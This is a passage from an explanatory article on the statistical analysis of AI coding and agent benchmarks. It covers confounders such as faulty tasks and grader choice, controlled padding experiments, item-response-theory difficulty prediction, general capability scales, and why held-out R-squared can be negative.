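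On ProjDevBench, long attempts were a sign of a hard project, but the relation between attempt length and success can reverse when an analyst compares models instead of tasks. In RoadmapBench, Seed-2.0-Pro took by far the fewest turns, about 40 per task, and solved the smallest share of tasks (5.2%). We calculated a Spearman correlation of 0.57 between average turns and the share of tasks solved across the 13 models. Weak models may give up early, which would make long attempts a sign of a capable model.

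Including a record of the attempt, such as the number of turns, in a regression can also hide a real effect. Suppose long solutions make models fail because they require more steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. A regression that holds the number of turns constant would then understate the effect of solution length. Analysts also can't use such a record to estimate the difficulty of a new task before running models on it.

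### Faulty tasks and the missing comparison

A model can also fail because a task is faulty. Suppose models fail half of all sound tasks, regardless of length, and every faulty one. If 10% of the short tasks and 30% of the long ones are faulty, the failure rates are 55% and 65%. An analyst who didn't know about the faults would attribute the ten-point difference to length.

Sharifloo and colleagues found such faults on BCB-Hard, including tests that depend on column names the instructions don't give. The clearest evidence comes from tasks that Llama 3.3 70B solved and other models failed. In one, which involved going through the addresses in a computer network, Claude Sonnet 4 failed after skipping two special addresses, as Python programmers normally would, while Llama passed by including every address, as the instructions literally said. Following instructions literally may explain why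 Llama had the fewest failures on BCB-Hard, although it was one of the weaker models on the other benchmarks.

Apart from these tasks, the researchers inspected only the 114 tasks that every model failed, 76 of them on BCB-Hard. They don't say how many of the 76 are ambiguous, but suppose that 40 are. If 38 of the other 72 BCB-Hard tasks are also ambiguous, the share is 53% in both groups, and ambiguity doesn't explain which tasks models fail. If only 12 of the 72 are ambiguous, ambiguity may explain many of the failures. An analyst can't tell which is the case without inspecting both groups, preferably using raters who don't know the results. Raters who know that every model failed a task will probably look harder for something wrong with it.

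Benchmark makers can also repair faults before publishing. Xu and colleagues had agents of three ability levels attempt every task, attributed each failure to the task or the agent, and fixed the faulty tasks. But they also accepted a task only if agents of different ability levels scored differently on it. This makes the benchmark better at ranking models, but anyone studying its failure rates has to allow for the selection.

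*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) shows how grading can affect results more than the agent's work does. Agents attempted 206 office tasks involving email, calendars and similar tools. For 54 of these, they apparently lacked a required tool or had the wrong user's data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still passed 48.1% of the 54 tasks, compared with 28.3% of the others. The paper notes that the two groups also differ in other ways, including that a language model was the only grader for 42.6% of the 54 tasks but for just 13.2% of the rest.

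Singh and colleagues are similarly careful about the number of areas a task covers, such as messages and contacts, which does seem to matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 37.7% of tasks that cover one area, 34.0% of those that cover two, 16.7% with three and 14.3% with four. They write that these results "associate broader domain coverage with lower task success", and add that the groups contain different kinds of task and that only seven tasks cover four areas. The model passed one of those seven, so the 95% confidence interval for its pass rate on four-area tasks runs from about 3% to 51%.

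They were surprised that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 11.8% of the tasks labeled easiest, compared with 42.1% of the middle group and 23.5% of the hardest. They say their analysis doesn't establish why.

### Changing one feature and nothing else

The most direct way to find out whether a feature causes failure is to change it while keeping the rest of the task the same. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) did this for prompt length by inserting different amounts of blank space into tasks from several benchmarks, including all 164 HumanEval tasks. It tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

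One model solved 57.3% of the HumanEval tasks without padding. Its accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points (a net 17 tasks) with the least padding and by 31.7 points with the most. The other model started at 34.8% and lost between 4.9 and 11.0 points. Every version contained the same problems, so a difference in the problems can't explain the drops.

The experiment supports only the narrow conclusion that extra prompt length by itself can make these two models fail. Ordinary long prompts usually contain more requirements than padded ones, and those requirements could matter more than the length itself. Padding may also affect newer models less.

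Solution length is much harder to change in isolation, because a task with a longer solution usually has more requirements. An analyst could write two versions of each task with the same topic, style and type of test, but add a step to the calculation in the second. If models failed the second version more often, the extra step would be the likely cause. The analyst would still need to check that the longer instructions were equally clear.

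These experiments also need far fewer tasks, because they compare results within each task. We estimated how many tasks it would take to detect a ten-point rise in failure rate with 80% power, using six models and the variation in failure rates on LiveCodeBench. Comparing two separate sets of tasks would take about 224 tasks per set. Comparing two versions of each task would take about 30 tasks if the extra step had the same effect on all of them, or about 61 if the effect varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points.

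### Predicting the difficulty of new tasks

An analyst can also test a feature by using it to predict failures on held-out tasks, which weren't used to fit the statistical model. This exposes patterns that appeared in the original tasks only by chance. Predicting failures could also save money by reducing the number of benchmark runs needed. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an average cost of $350 to $500 to run one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of software issues.

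Their method builds on item response theory, which educational testers use to score exams. In its simplest form, each agent has an ability *θ* and each task has a difficulty *β*. The probability that the agent succeeds is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *β*)).

If an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, the probability that it passes is 50%. The probability rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. The abilities and difficulties are those that best fit the table of passes and fails. If every agent attempts every task, this version ranks the tasks in the same order as their failure rates. It is more useful when different agents attempted different tasks, because the estimated difficulties account for how strong those agents were.

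On its own, this method can't estimate the difficulty of a task that no agent has attempted. Ge and colleagues therefore add a second step, which predicts difficulty from task features:

1. Fit the abilities and difficulties using the training tasks.
2. Fit a linear equation that predicts each training task's difficulty from its features.
3. Use the equation to estimate the difficulty of each held-out task.
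4. Combine this estimate with each agent's ability to predict whether the agent will succeed.

For step 2 they use ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. It chooses the coefficients that minimize

(sum of squared errors) + *λ* × (sum of squared coefficients),

where a higher *λ* means a stronger penalty. The penalty helps when features overlap. We applied it with *λ* = 1 to the example with lines and branches, after putting both features on a common scale. Ordinary regression gave coefficients of 0.03 for length and 1.80 for branches in the first run, and 2.32 and -0.60 in the second. Ridge regression gave 0.63 and 1.09 in the first run, and 1.19 and 0.42 in the second. These are more stable, but the penalty tends to share the credit between overlapping features even if only one of them matters.

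Ge and colleagues used two kinds of features. The first kind is a set of grades that language models gave each task on 15 criteria, such as how complex the required fix is and how easily someone could verify it. The graders could see the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution. The second kind is a text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text, in this case the problem and its solution.

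They tested the predictions with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the tasks into five groups, fits the equation on four, predicts the fifth, and repeats until every group has been held out once. Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure.

| Prediction based on | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
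|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate (baseline) | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Text embedding | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| Graded features | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Both kinds of features | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Difficulty fitted with the held-out results (upper bound) | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The baseline ignores the task, yet it scores well above 0.5 because some agents are much better than others. The features therefore have to beat the baseline, and they did so significantly on all four benchmarks, even after Holm's correction. We calculate that the two kinds of features together close 54% of the gap between the baseline and the upper bound on SWE-bench Verified, 41% on SWE-bench Pro, 35% on GSO and 30% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The other three benchmarks may have sources of difficulty that are harder to measure.

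These scores are probably slightly too high. Ge and colleagues picked the 15 graded features by hand from a list of 28, choosing those that were useful across the benchmarks. To limit the resulting bias, they randomly divided the tasks once for choosing features and again for the final test. But both divisions contain the same tasks, so results on the "held-out" tasks had already influenced which features they used.

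The choice of grader also affects the scores. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the grading. In a separate comparison on GSO, a benchmark about making programs faster, the combined features scored 0.804 with Claude Opus 4.6's grades and 0.701 with GPT-5.4's. The lower score is below the baseline in the table.

Predicting results on a new benchmark is harder. When Ge and colleagues fitted their method on three benchmarks and tested it on SWE-bench Pro, the graded features scored 0.696, against a baseline of 0.571 and an upper bound of 0.913. With GSO held out, the features scored 0.743, against a baseline of 0.637 and an upper bound of 0.912. Adding the embedding lowered both scores, although it had usually helped slightly within a single benchmark. The embedding may have captured patterns specific to the benchmarks used for fitting.

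### Rating tasks on general scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) looks for features that apply to any kind of task. It defines detailed scales for 18 demands, including logical reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge. GPT-4o rated more than 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, mostly from 0 to 5. A 19th feature records how hard it is to guess the answer, since multiple-choice questions are easier to guess.

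They then trained predictors to estimate whether each of 15 language models would answer a question correctly. They tested the predictors on new questions from familiar tasks, new types of task and entire held-out benchmarks. The scores mean the same as before, but Zhou and colleagues calculated them separately for each model and then took a weighted average.

| Features used | New questions | New types of task | New benchmarks |
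|---|---|---|---|
| All 19, plus the model's identity | 0.838 | 0.812 | 0.735 |
| The six most important | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| All except atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

The predictions become less accurate as the test data differs more from the training data. On new benchmarks, six features did about as well as all 19, so the additional features helped mainly on familiar material.

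The last row suggests a problem with the benchmarks. Atypicality is how unusual a question is, and volume is roughly how much work it takes. Zhou and colleagues consider these two features and guessability extraneous because the benchmarks don't claim to measure them. Yet these three features predict a large part of models' success without any information about the reasoning or knowledge a question requires.

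These scores can't be compared directly with those from *Agent Psychometrics*. Each score here covers only one model, so making the same prediction for every question scores 0.5. The 20 benchmarks also range from date arithmetic to chemistry, and a wide spread of difficulty makes successes and failures easier to tell apart.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the company's own account of the study, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This is probably the researchers' score of 0.881 for GPT-4o on new questions from familiar tasks. If so, it is not the percentage of predictions that were correct. GPT-4o answered 71.3% of the questions correctly, so someone who always predicted success would be right that often but would score only 0.5 on the researchers' measure. In the version that covers all models at once, GPT-4o's score fell from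 0.883 on new questions to 0.799 on new benchmarks.

### Why R-squared can be negative on new tasks

On held-out tasks, a regression can do worse than predicting the average for every task, which makes its R-squared negative.

The line fitted to the five-task example at the start predicts about 0.134 failures per line of code. Suppose the six models then attempt four new tasks.

| Lines in reference solution | Models that failed | Prediction | Squared error |
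|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.67 | 2.78 |
| 30 | 4 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 45 | 3 | 6.01 | 9.04 |

The squared errors add up to 12.27. Predicting the average of 2.5 failures for every task would give a total of 5.00, so R-squared is 1 − 12.27/5.00, or −1.45. Solution length may still be related to failure, but the line fitted to five tasks was too steep for these four.

Extra features make this more likely. When a regression is fitted to 22 tasks using six features unrelated to the outcome, its R-squared on those tasks averages 0.29. We calculate that its R-squared on new tasks would be about -0.43, assuming normally distributed data. If it were fitted to 148 tasks, its R-squared on new tasks would be about -0.04.

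A relation can also be real on one benchmark and predict poorly on another. In the four-benchmark study, LiveCodeBench solutions average 29.5 lines and models fail 47% of attempts, while BCB-Hard solutions average 15.9 lines and models fail 72%. Longer solutions go with more failures on LiveCodeBench, so a linear fit to LiveCodeBench would predict an average failure rate below 47% for BCB-Hard. Even if length accounts for 15% of the variation within BCB-Hard, R-squared for these predictions would be -0.33 at best.

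### Why a good prediction doesn't prove a cause

Testing on held-out tasks guards against chance patterns but not against confounders, which are usually present in the held-out tasks too. In EmailBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed eight of nine tasks about organizing folders but only two of twelve about changing a calendar. A feature that records whether the instructions contain the word "folder" would probably predict success on new EmailBench tasks as well, but adding the word to a calendar task would not help the model.

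A different benchmark provides a stricter test because it will lack some of the confounders. But others are common to many benchmarks. For example, tasks with long solutions may generally have more requirements and more chances for a faulty test, so solution length could predict failure on many benchmarks without causing it.

Ge and colleagues raised their score on SWE-bench Verified from 0.786 to 0.845 by adding features from the tests, the reference solution and the code repository to those from the problem statement. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether these materials make a task difficult or only reveal difficulty that was already there, although they think their design supports the first explanation. They suggest creating versions of the same task that differ in one aspect of these materials.

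A benchmark maker who wants to estimate the difficulty of 100 new tasks can use any feature that predicts failure well, whether or not it causes failure, as long as the new tasks resemble the old ones. A developer who wants a model to fail less often needs to know the cause. For example, training the model on longer programs will help little if it fails because the instructions are ambiguous.
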